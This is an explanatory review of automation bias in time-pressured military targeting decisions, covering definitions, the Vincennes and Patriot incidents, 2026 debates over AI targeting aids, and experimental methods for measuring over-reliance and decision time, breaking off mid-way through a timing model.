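# Automation bias in time-pressured targeting decisions: do computer recommendations speed up or distort human choices?

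## Recommendations, human decisions and the two ways to go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. Psychologists described it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since studied it in medicine and industrial process control. Military targeting is the work of finding a possible target, identifying it and deciding whether to attack. Automation bias matters there because a person may have only seconds to decide, and computers increasingly recommend an answer. The recommendation may save time, but it may make the person either more or less likely to be right.

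### What the computer does and what it leaves to the person

A decision support system ("the aid" for short) is software that gives a person information or a recommended answer and leaves the decision to the person. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) contrasts such systems with automated weapons, which have some ability to select or engage targets by themselves, and counts many military uses of AI in the recent Middle Eastern wars as decision support. The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

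In practice the line is gradual. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory primer on air defence, reproduce a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if the operator approves. At level 6 the operator has only a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, and at level 10 the computer ignores the operator. Up to level 5 nothing happens unless a person agrees, so the decision still belongs to the person, but from level 6 on, a person who does nothing has in effect agreed.

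Suppose an operator at a ship's radar console has ten seconds to call an approaching unknown aircraft friendly or enemy. The screen shows the aircraft's speed, altitude and heading, and whether it has answered an electronic request to identify itself. Without a computer aid, the operator has to weigh all of this alone. An aid adds a recommendation by displaying the word "enemy" beside the aircraft's track. The operator can treat that word as one more piece of evidence and check it against the altitude and heading, or save time by accepting it unchecked. Time pressure, by which researchers mean a limit short enough to restrict how much the operator can check, makes accepting it unchecked more tempting.

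A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as firing at a friendly aircraft that the aid has labeled hostile. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, such as doing nothing about an approaching enemy aircraft that the aid did not flag. The difficulty of watching a quiet screen contributes a good deal to omission errors. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little was happening.

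The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, rejecting an automated recommendation when following it would have been better. Here the aid correctly labels the aircraft friendly, but the operator overrules it and fires. Bad experience with a machine can cause this. Hawley and colleagues report research showing that trust recovers slowly after automation fails, so an operator who has seen several false labels may keep discounting correct ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that someone free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms and may instead rely on the aid about as much as it deserves.

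How much weight a recommendation deserves depends on what else the operator knows, so a commission error does not by itself prove automation bias. If an aid is right about 90 aircraft in every 100 and an operator working alone is right about 70, an operator who always follows the aid will make 10 mistakes per hundred aircraft instead of 30. All 10 come from following wrong advice, but following it was sensible if the operator had nothing better to go on. The error suggests bias when the operator had better evidence and neglected it. For example, the altitude and heading on the same screen may have plainly indicated a friendly aircraft, but the operator did not look at them, or looked and discounted them. Likewise, an operator who rejects a correct label because the other readings happened to be misleading has made a mistake, but that mistake is not good evidence of aversion to the machine.

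### Where the idea came from

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in research on automated cockpits. They were concerned with pilots who did not use the instruments in front of them that contradicted the automation. Hawley and colleagues, crediting a 1996 chapter by the pair, write that in air defence, relying on automated decisions can make operators less attentive to contradictory information. Kahn and colleagues repeat a much-quoted description from this literature of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that operators use the cue as a rule of thumb instead of carefully looking for and weighing information.

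In one cockpit study from those years, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. People's accounts of how they rely on a machine are therefore poor evidence of what they do, and researchers turned to observing choices, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did in a 1999 laboratory experiment.

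### Two cases from air defence

Writers on the subject often cite two incidents, one for each way of going wrong. Both fit the definitions less neatly than these writers usually suggest.

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays their movements to the crew. Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can cause. They say Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

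The official inquiry, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports a narrower conclusion. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the investigators found that the crew misinterpreted Aegis data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing at a modest speed inside a civil air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending towards the ship as fast as a fighter. Fogarty wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

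The crew of the Vincennes misread a correct display, which is not quite the same as rejecting a recommendation. They formed a belief early, in the middle of a battle, and the numbers on the screen did not change it. The result resembles algorithm aversion, since people gave correct machine output too little weight, but on Fogarty's account the cause was misperception under stress and had little to do with distrust of computers. Persuading the crew to trust Aegis more would not obviously have helped if they believed they were already acting on what it showed.

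The opposite case is the Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system. Its software classifies radar tracks and automates part of the decision to fire. Hawley and colleagues write that Patriot units successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. But this also resulted in what they call an unacceptable number of "fratricidal engagements", or attacks on friendly forces, especially in the 2003 Iraq war. They attribute these attacks to the system misclassifying friendly aircraft.

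Misclassification is a fault in the machine, while automation bias is a possible reason why people failed to catch it, so the two need separate evidence. In automatic mode, a Patriot operator is closer to level 6 on Sheridan's scale than to level 4, because the machine will act unless somebody intervenes. Hawley and colleagues describe the switch into that mode as handing control to the computer. Supervising such a machine is a different job from deciding whether to accept a suggestion, and results from one may not apply to the other.

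*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technologies differently, and that choices of training, doctrine and procedure can embed automation bias. This is plausible, and it complicates any simple contrast between a crew that trusted the machine too little and one that trusted it too much, because the two services had trained their people to treat the machine differently before either incident.

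### Why the question is pressing in 2026

The United States now uses decision support in targeting on a large scale. Its Maven Smart System applies AI to satellite images and other intelligence to identify possible targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command used it extensively in the war with Iran to get information to commanders faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that the advantage of AI extends to "targeting cycles" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). On 16 September 2026, witnesses at the hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, held by the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, questioned the usual reassurance that a human still approves each decision. One of them, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not prove that a person is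 in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A presidential memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" of military AI but does not specify who would conduct it or what it would look like (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

Human approval is a real check only if people notice and reject wrong recommendations. Requiring it adds a few seconds and a signature but prevents few errors if people approve most of the wrong recommendations they see.

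### Why reports from the field cannot settle it

The record of recent wars does not readily answer the question, because much of it is secret or disputed. On the first day of the war with Iran, US air strikes on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg News reported that Pentagon investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI among the causes. The Pentagon had not published the investigation as of October 2026, according to The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*), so no published official finding yet ties the strike to a computer aid. Three senators have asked inspectors general to examine this and another reported failure, but the material they released does not independently establish either one, according to Gulf News (*3 US Senators seek probe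 of US military AI failures*). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military has only a limited ability to tell whether AI contributed to a given harm, as Oliverio also reported.

Observers disagree about how Israeli forces used Lavender, a system that generated lists of suspected combatants in Gaza. An article in Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions. Kahn and colleagues think the widely repeated claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike is likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, some of what looked like bias among operators was policy set by their commanders.

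Early official statements can mislead as well. After the Vincennes shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty's investigation found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at a speed of 400 to 475 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

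Full disclosure would remove these obstacles but leave a deeper one. Saying that an aid distorted a decision means that the same person, with the same evidence and time, would have decided better without it, and nobody observes that second decision. Even if the Pentagon does publish a finding of over-reliance at Minab, it would not show whether analysts working by hand from the same outdated imagery would have chosen the same building or paused over it. Investigations also start from disasters. They seldom count the times an aid helped somebody avoid a mistake or an operator overruled a bad label, and without those counts there is no error rate to compare.

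An experiment can supply the missing comparison. The experimenter knows which aircraft are friendly, and can give the aid to only some participants, or ask each participant for an answer before and after the recommendation appears. The experimenter can also make chosen recommendations wrong on purpose (planted errors) and count how many people follow them. Experiments are less realistic, however, because nobody dies when a participant misidentifies an aircraft. Suitable participants are also scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited, and for some questions the best available evidence comes from people who screen luggage or read pathology slides.

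## How automation bias is measured in a choice task

In the simplest experiment on automation bias, a participant classifies a pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy, and an aid recommends one of the two answers. Even this task yields several measures of bias, and researchers have not settled on one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found limited consensus on how to measure this.

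### Answer first or advice first

In an answer-first design, the participant answers alone, sees the recommendation and may then change the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this design to research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor framework. The design lets the experimenter see what each person thought of each aircraft before the recommendation appeared. If someone switches from "friendly" to "enemy" after the screen shows "enemy", the change is on record. Raees and Papangelis counted 20 experiments of this kind among their 22.

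In an advice-first design, the participant sees the recommendation before answering. Only four of the 22 experiments used this design, some alongside the other one. It is closer to ordinary use, where an aid normally displays its label without waiting for the operator's opinion. The drawback is that researchers can't tell a participant who was swayed by the recommendation from one who would have given the same answer without it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes software in Catalan prisons that rates an inmate's risk of reoffending before an official confirms or changes the rating. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. They may be accepting its ratings blindly, but an official who studies the file and reaches the same rating leaves the same record as one who confirms it without reading the file.

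Asking for an answer first avoids this problem but may create another, because people can become committed to an answer once they give it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw a real AI tool's output together with the image. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. Fogliato and colleagues draw possible reasons from earlier psychological research: people dislike abandoning work they have already done, they look for evidence that confirms what they think, and they regret a decision more if they reversed it, even when the reversal improved the result.

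An answer-first experiment may therefore understate how strongly the same aid would sway people who saw its advice at the start. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues, in which lay participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, detected no difference between the two orders. Agudo and colleagues did find a difference when they asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI, whose assessment was wrong in the last case. People judged less accurately if they saw the wrong assessment before giving their own judgement. But advice cannot influence a judgement given before it appears, so this comparison measures the effect of having advice at all as well as the effect of its timing.

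A delay between the unaided and aided judgments can reduce the first answer's influence on the second. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had specialists judge the same tissue images alone and then, two weeks later, with an aid. But people's judgments vary from one day to the next, so some answers would have changed without any aid.

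### Four outcomes and a baseline

Whichever order the experimenter chooses, each recommendation is right or wrong, and each participant's final answer is either the recommended one or the other one. The names in this table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

| | Participant gives the recommended answer | Participant gives the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override (possible algorithm aversion) |
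| Recommendation wrong | Detrimental adherence (a commission error) | Corrective override |

Experimenters compute the rates separately for trials with correct advice and trials with wrong advice. If people give the recommended answer on 95% of the trials with correct advice, they override the advice on the other 5% of those trials.

Merging the rows into one overall following rate hides whether people reject incorrect recommendations or correct ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They get every case right if they reject exactly the incorrect recommendations, but only a third of the cases right if every recommendation they reject is correct.

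The table also counts mere agreement as following. A participant who has already decided that an aircraft is an enemy, and then sees the aid recommend "enemy", has not relied on the aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore leaves out every trial on which the participant's first answer and the advice agree. If the task has only two possible answers, either the participant or the aid must be right on each remaining trial. The experimenter counts how often participants kept their answer when they were right and the aid was wrong, and how often they changed it when they were wrong and the aid was right.

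Whether a behaviour counts as over-reliance can depend on the definition used. Suppose a participant wrongly calls an aircraft friendly, the aid then also recommends "friendly", and the participant keeps the answer. Raees and Papangelis show that the older, broader definition classes this as over-reliance because the participant's final answer matches a wrong recommendation. The stricter definition leaves the case unclassified. It seems preferable for measuring automation bias, since the participant made the mistake before seeing any advice, but it requires an experiment that records an answer before showing the advice.

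If participants give no first answer, the experimenter needs a second group to judge the same aircraft without the aid. Suppose participants get 50% of the aircraft wrong when the aid is wrong. If the no-aid group gets 20% of those aircraft wrong, the advice accounts for only 30 of the 50 percentage points. Both groups must judge the same aircraft because real aids tend to fail on unclear pictures, which people also find difficult. If the no-aid group judged easier aircraft, the experimenter would mistake the effect of unclear pictures for an effect of the aid. Experimenters can also avoid this problem by assigning the aid's errors at random, so that wrong advice is equally likely for easy and hard aircraft.

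An answer-first experiment also needs a control group that answers twice without advice, though researchers often leave it out. People sometimes change their answers just because they get a second chance, and the control group would show how often this happens. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, the trials without a recommendation ended after the first identification, so the experiment did not measure this.

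### How a misleading aid can still raise accuracy

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. A person working alone is right about 80% of aircraft. With an aid, the same person is right 95% of the time when the recommendation is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If r is the aid's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are right, then

accuracy with the aid = r × 95% + (1 − r) × 50%.

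With a 90% reliable aid, overall accuracy is 85.5% plus 5%, or 90.5%. With a 60% reliable aid, it is 57% plus 20%, or 77%, which is worse than the 80% achieved with no aid. The aid breaks even when the total gain from trials where it is right equals the total loss from trials where it is wrong. Accuracy rises 15 points (from 80% to 95%) when the aid is right and falls 30 points (from 80% to 50%) when it is wrong, so to break even the aid must be right twice as often as it is wrong, a reliability of two-thirds, or about 67%.

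The 90% reliable aid therefore raises overall accuracy by 10.5 points but lowers accuracy by 30 points on the trials where it is wrong. A buyer who wants fewer mistakes overall would care most about the gain, while a safety engineer testing whether operators can catch the aid's errors would care about the loss.

The break-even point depends on how people respond to the aid, and responses vary a good deal. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after AI feedback when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, the break-even reliability for such an aid is only about 26%. Among the students in the sample, accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6, so the break-even reliability is about 42%. These figures compare accuracy before and after the feedback, so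 a second look at the images may have contributed to the gains.

*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a US Army Research Laboratory study of simulated tank gunners, cites a meta-analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon in which automation less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. The 70% figure appears often in this field. It is close to the 67% in the example only by coincidence, because the example's rates are invented and different ones would give a different answer. Wickens and Dixon also report that operators often ignore alerts from an aid that is less than about 70% reliable. The formula, however, assumes that people respond to a 60% reliable aid just as they do to a 90% reliable one. If they notice that the aid is poor and disregard it, their accuracy will stay closer to the 80% they manage alone.

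### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A person with nothing better to go on can be sensible to follow advice that turns out to be wrong, so even a 30-point loss on wrong trials may not be automation bias. To work out what a sensible person would do, suppose again that the person alone is right about 80% of the time and the aid about 90%. Suppose also that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common and that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. Out of 100 aircraft, on average, the aid will be right and the person wrong on 18 (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), and the person will be right and the aid wrong on 8 (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The aid is therefore right on 18 of the 26 aircraft they disagree about, or 69%.

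A person who knows only these averages should accept the aid's answer in every disagreement, which raises their accuracy from 80% to 90%. Following the aid in a random 69% of disagreements, to match how often it is right in them, would settle only about 57% of them correctly. But an experimenter who looked only at the planted errors would see the person who always accepts the aid's answer follow every one.

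People usually know more than the averages, though, because they can see that some pictures are clearer than others. Suppose half the pictures are clear and half are blurred, and a person working alone correctly identifies 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the blurred ones, so the average is still 80%. Suppose also that the aid correctly identifies 90% of each kind. When the two disagree, the aid is right about 32% of the time on clear pictures and 83% of the time on blurred ones, so the person should keep their own answer when the picture is clear and follow the aid when it is blurred. Someone who did this would follow the aid in about 73% of disagreements and correctly identify about 92.5% of all aircraft, compared with 80% for the person alone and 90% for the aid alone.

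That 73% is the benchmark in this example. Someone who follows the aid more often than that shows automation bias, because they must also be deferring to it on clear pictures, where their own evidence is better. When the aid is wrong, even the ideal participant gets only 47.5% of the aircraft right, against 80% alone, a loss of 32.5 points that is slightly larger than the 30-point loss in the earlier example. A large loss on planted errors therefore shows that wrong advice misleads people, but to show that they trusted the aid too much, researchers have to compare their choices with what a sensible person could have done with the same information.

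The benchmark depends on whether the person and the aid tend to make errors on the same pictures. If they do, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of the disagreements. If both correctly identify 76 aircraft in 100 instead of 72, they disagree on 18, and the aid is right on 14 of those, or 78%. The benchmark also depends on the mix of aircraft. When nearly all of them are civilian airliners, a recommendation of "enemy" deserves less weight than one of "friendly" from the same aid.

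Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this reasoning in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure reliance as the probability that a person chooses the aid's answer when it differs from the person's own. A person over-relies on the aid if this probability is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

Guo and colleagues also separate two ways of losing accuracy: reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A participant in the example above might follow the aid in 73% of disagreements, the ideal rate, but pick them at random, ignoring how clear the pictures are. That participant would be right about only 87% of aircraft, less than the aid alone. Guo and colleagues note that the usual measures contradict each other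 in such a case. Doing worse than the aid suggests too little reliance on it, but most of the mistakes come from accepting its wrong answers, which suggests too much.

This distinction changes the interpretation of at least one well-known experiment. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online participants answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI more than the benchmark, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. If that is right, telling people to trust the AI less would not have helped much, and they needed a better way to spot its mistakes. The main analysis probably exaggerates the discrimination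 loss because it compares participants with an ideal person fitted to the experiment's own results, but Guo and colleagues say a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions.

### Weight of advice

When a task calls for a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

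For example, an operator first puts the chance that an aircraft is hostile at 40%. The aid displays 80%, and the operator settles on 60%. The operator moved 20 points of the 40-point gap, so the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the operator ignored the aid, and 1 means the operator adopted its figure. The measure is undefined if the first estimate already equals the advice, and negative if the operator moves away from it.

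Rosbach and colleagues use a variant that divides the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. The two formulas agree when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, but differ when somebody moves away from the advice. An operator who drops from 40% to 20% after seeing the aid's 80% has a weight of advice of −0.5, but a score of +0.25 on the variant. People who ignore the aid and are simply inconsistent can therefore appear to rely on it somewhat when the variant is used. This is a particular concern when the two estimates are made two weeks apart.

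Like a high switching rate, a high weight of advice does not prove bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites a suggestion that a rational person would move about halfway towards outside advice. That is reasonable if the person and the aid are equally accurate. But if their errors are independent and the aid's are typically half the size of the person's, the best weight on the aid is 0.8, so moving only halfway gives it too little weight.

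### Sensitivity and response criterion

Accuracy alone may also fail to show how an aid has changed someone's judgement. In the X-rays that Fogliato and colleagues used, only 91 of 1,320 possible findings were present. A radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have been right 93% of the time without finding a single abnormality. Similarly, an operator monitoring mostly airliners could score high accuracy without identifying a single threat.

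Signal-detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and hearing, deals with this by splitting performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the operator demands before saying "enemy". Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of enemy aircraft that the operator calls enemy) and the false-alarm rate (the share of friendly aircraft that the operator calls enemy):

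sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative criterion means the operator leans towards "enemy". The following figures are invented.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
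| Aid A | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Aid B | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Both aids help the operator catch 90% of enemy aircraft. Aid B makes the operator better at telling enemy aircraft from friendly ones. Aid A only makes the operator more willing to say "enemy", so more friendly aircraft come under fire. An evaluation that counted only the enemy aircraft caught would rate the aids as equal.

A shift in the criterion can be reasonable. If an unidentified aircraft may be about to sink the ship, it can make sense to fire on weaker evidence. A recommendation of "enemy" is also evidence, so a sensible operator will require less from the other instruments after seeing it. How much less depends on how reliable the aid is, how common enemy aircraft are and how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so a claim of bias again needs a benchmark.

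### Choosing the denominator

Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers divide errors by different numbers of trials. In the earlier example with the 90% reliable aid, 1,000 trials contain 100 wrong recommendations, and people err on 50 of those. Those 50 errors are 5% of all trials but 50% of the trials with wrong advice. After subtracting the mistakes people would have made without the aid, the wrong advice accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points.

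The choice of denominator also changes the reported rate in real experiments. Rosbach and colleagues report a bias rate of 7%, because wrong advice overturned a right answer in 38 of 560 aided estimates. But participants adopted advice that contradicted their own judgement only 67 times, and the 38 cases are 57% of those. Kahn and colleagues put automation bias at 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for West Point cadets as a share of all the trials they counted. For trials on which the AI's advice was wrong, their statistical model gives 18.2% and 8.3%. Comparing the public's 9.0% with the cadets' 8.3% would wrongly suggest that the two groups hardly differed, because those rates have different denominators.

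Studies differ in what they count as a "switch". *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) counts a switch only when the participant changes an answer to match the AI's. Kahn and colleagues' main measure counts any change of answer, including a change away from the recommendation.

### How often the aid is wrong

Experimenters include far more errors than a useful aid would make in real use. Four of the eight kinds of advice in Kahn and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as were one in three AI assessments in Agudo and colleagues' experiment. In a mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the 40 main recommendations were wrong.

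Experiments use aids that err often mostly to get enough trials with wrong advice. If an aid errs once in 100 recommendations, 200 people who judge ten aircraft each will produce only about 20 such trials. But participants who notice several mistakes may become more careful than an operator whose aid has been right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Dratsch and colleagues tried to counter this by making the first ten recommendations correct, to establish the system's credibility before the errors began.

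The mix of trials also distorts overall accuracy. In the invented example, an experimenter who made half the recommendations wrong would measure 72.5% accuracy and might conclude that the aid does harm, although at its normal 90% reliability it would raise accuracy to 90.5%. The experimenter could recalculate the result for the reliability expected in service, but only by assuming that people would respond to rare errors as they did to frequent ones. The separate rates for trials with right and wrong recommendations are therefore more informative than the average.

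### Silence, speed and trust

An answer-first experiment with a recommendation on every trial cannot detect omission errors, because the aid never fails to give an alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study. Measuring omission errors requires a monitoring task in which some threats appear without an alert and participants can act on their own initiative.

The tank-gunner study used this kind of task. Participants watched for threats around a simulated vehicle while controlling a robot, and a vibrating belt showed them the direction of possible targets. In one experiment, the aid was prone to either false alarms or misses. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, from reliance, which here has the narrower meaning of taking no precautions when there is no alert. One theory is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.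 Other experiments have found that frequent false alarms reduce both, perhaps because people come to distrust the whole system. If so, measuring only commission errors would leave out part of the harm false alarms do.

Experimenters can also easily forget to record decision time, measured from the appearance of the case to the final response. Suppose an aid leaves accuracy at 80% but cuts the average decision from nine seconds to five. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would conclude that the aid had no effect. The order of answer and advice also matters for timing, because an answer-first design requires two responses where an operator in service would normally give one. Fogliato and colleagues expected the answer-first design to take longer, but their radiologists spent about the same time in both orders. A task with a limit of a few seconds might give a different result.

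Questionnaires about trust do not reliably predict what people do, although they are inexpensive and popular. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included some subjective measure. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites one study in which reliance rose under complexity and uncertainty while trust stayed the same, and another in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label but followed it just as often. In Kahn and colleagues' study, the cadets and the public had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), but the public changed their answers considerably more often.

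## Does a recommendation shorten decision time?

In simulated targeting tasks, people usually decide faster when an aid gives them a correct recommendation. The armed forces claim much larger gains from AI, such as decisions made seven times faster or plans written 400 times faster. Most of these figures measure how quickly the computer works or how much a whole headquarters gets done, not how long a person takes to decide, which published accounts of military trials seldom report.

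### Machine time, decision time and process time

Machine time is how long the computer takes to produce a recommendation. Process time is the time from the first sight of a possible target to the attack. It includes collecting images, passing requests between offices, getting permission and choosing a weapon, as well as the person's decision.

Suppose the targeting chain takes an hour, including 12 seconds for one operator's decision. An aid that cuts the decision to 2 seconds shortens the hour by less than 0.3%. Software that sends requests for permission electronically might save half an hour, even though the person who grants permission takes just as long to decide. The time a machine takes to produce a recommendation matters mainly in relation to the time available for the decision. An operator who has ten seconds to identify an aircraft can do little with a recommendation that takes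 eight seconds to arrive, but planners with a 20-minute task would hardly notice the wait.

Specialists sometimes conflate these quantities. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, write that decision aids can speed up tactical decisions, "thereby shortening" the sensor-to-shooter loop. A faster decision shortens the loop only if the decision is what holds it up. If everyone is waiting for an aircraft to come within range, the time saved on the decision is spent waiting.

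### Decision times in the laboratory

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment with eighteen participants. In a simulated "sensor to shooter" task, they chose an enemy unit to attack and a friendly unit to attack it. They worked unaided and with four kinds of automated support. One kind, information automation, organised the relevant facts but left the choice to the participant. The other three were forms of decision automation, which recommended engagements and differed in how far they narrowed the options. The support was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. The researchers recorded the accuracy of each engagement decision and the time it took.

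Participants decided significantly faster with correct support than without any. Wrong support made them less accurate, and how much depended on the kind of support and its reliability. At 80% reliability, all three forms of decision automation reduced accuracy more than information automation did. At 60%, both information and decision automation reduced accuracy. Crocoll and Coury had already compared information with recommendations in a 1990 experiment on aircraft identification.

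The difference at 80% may arise because participants who receive only facts still have to compare them, and might notice one that looks out of place. A finished recommendation lets them skip the comparison, which saves time when the recommendation is right but removes a chance to catch a mistake. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman advised designers who cannot guarantee a fully reliable decision aid to provide information support instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data. The study had only eighteen participants to compare four kinds of support at two levels of reliability, so the evidence that correct support saves time is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the four kinds.

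Experimenters can also mistake the effect of practice for help from the aid. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* describes a similar engagement task in which every participant went through the conditions in the same order. They completed at least 20 practice trials, then 50 trials without an aid, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time (40 wrong recommendations). The researchers told participants beforehand that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and showed them how to verify its advice.

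This order suits a study of how people respond to errors after a run of good advice. It is less suited to measuring time saved, because participants had done at least 70 trials before first using the aid and would probably have become faster with practice alone. An experimenter can correct for this by giving half the participants the aided trials first, or by adding another unaided block at the end.

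Air traffic control is comparable because controllers search a display for aircraft on conflicting paths much as an air defence crew searches for threats. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. Imperfect automation significantly worsened their performance and left them more confident that they could manage without automation than reliable automation did. Controllers who feel that way may well go back to searching the whole display, which would reduce or eliminate the time saving even when the automation is right.

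The 2025 experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* tested automated cues in a task with no military content. Participants sorted shapes with and without the cues, and the researchers compared their efficiency with a baseline from the unaided trials. Participants were more efficient with valid cues than with invalid ones. In the first experiment, which used one type of aid at a time, the gain was greater on difficult shapes. The gain was less apparent in the second, which mixed reliable, unreliable and unaided trials in random order. Perhaps participants had to judge each cue afresh because the aid's quality kept changing.

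An aid may also save time that is not counted as decision time. In the simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, one person supervised a drone and a ground robot on a mission of about five minutes. When the drone found a possible target, the operator had six seconds to zoom in, examine it and mark it as enemy or unknown before it disappeared. The operator also had to steer the robot past obstacles, answer radio calls within five seconds and notice when a unit's icon moved on the map.

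In the main experiment, operators who had an automatic target recognition system for the drone task noticed more of the changes on the map, understood the situation better and reported a lower workload than operators who did everything by hand. The benefits for noticing changes and workload were larger when the system switched on only for operators who were missing too many changes. These gains suggest that the aid freed attention for the other tasks, which would not show up in a measure of target decision time alone.

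### The time saved by not checking

A simple model shows where the saving can come from. An operator takes 12 seconds to identify an aircraft alone. With an aid, the operator needs 2 seconds to read the recommendation and, if they decide to check it, another 10 seconds to go through the instruments. Then

expected decision time = reading time + share of cases checked × checking time.

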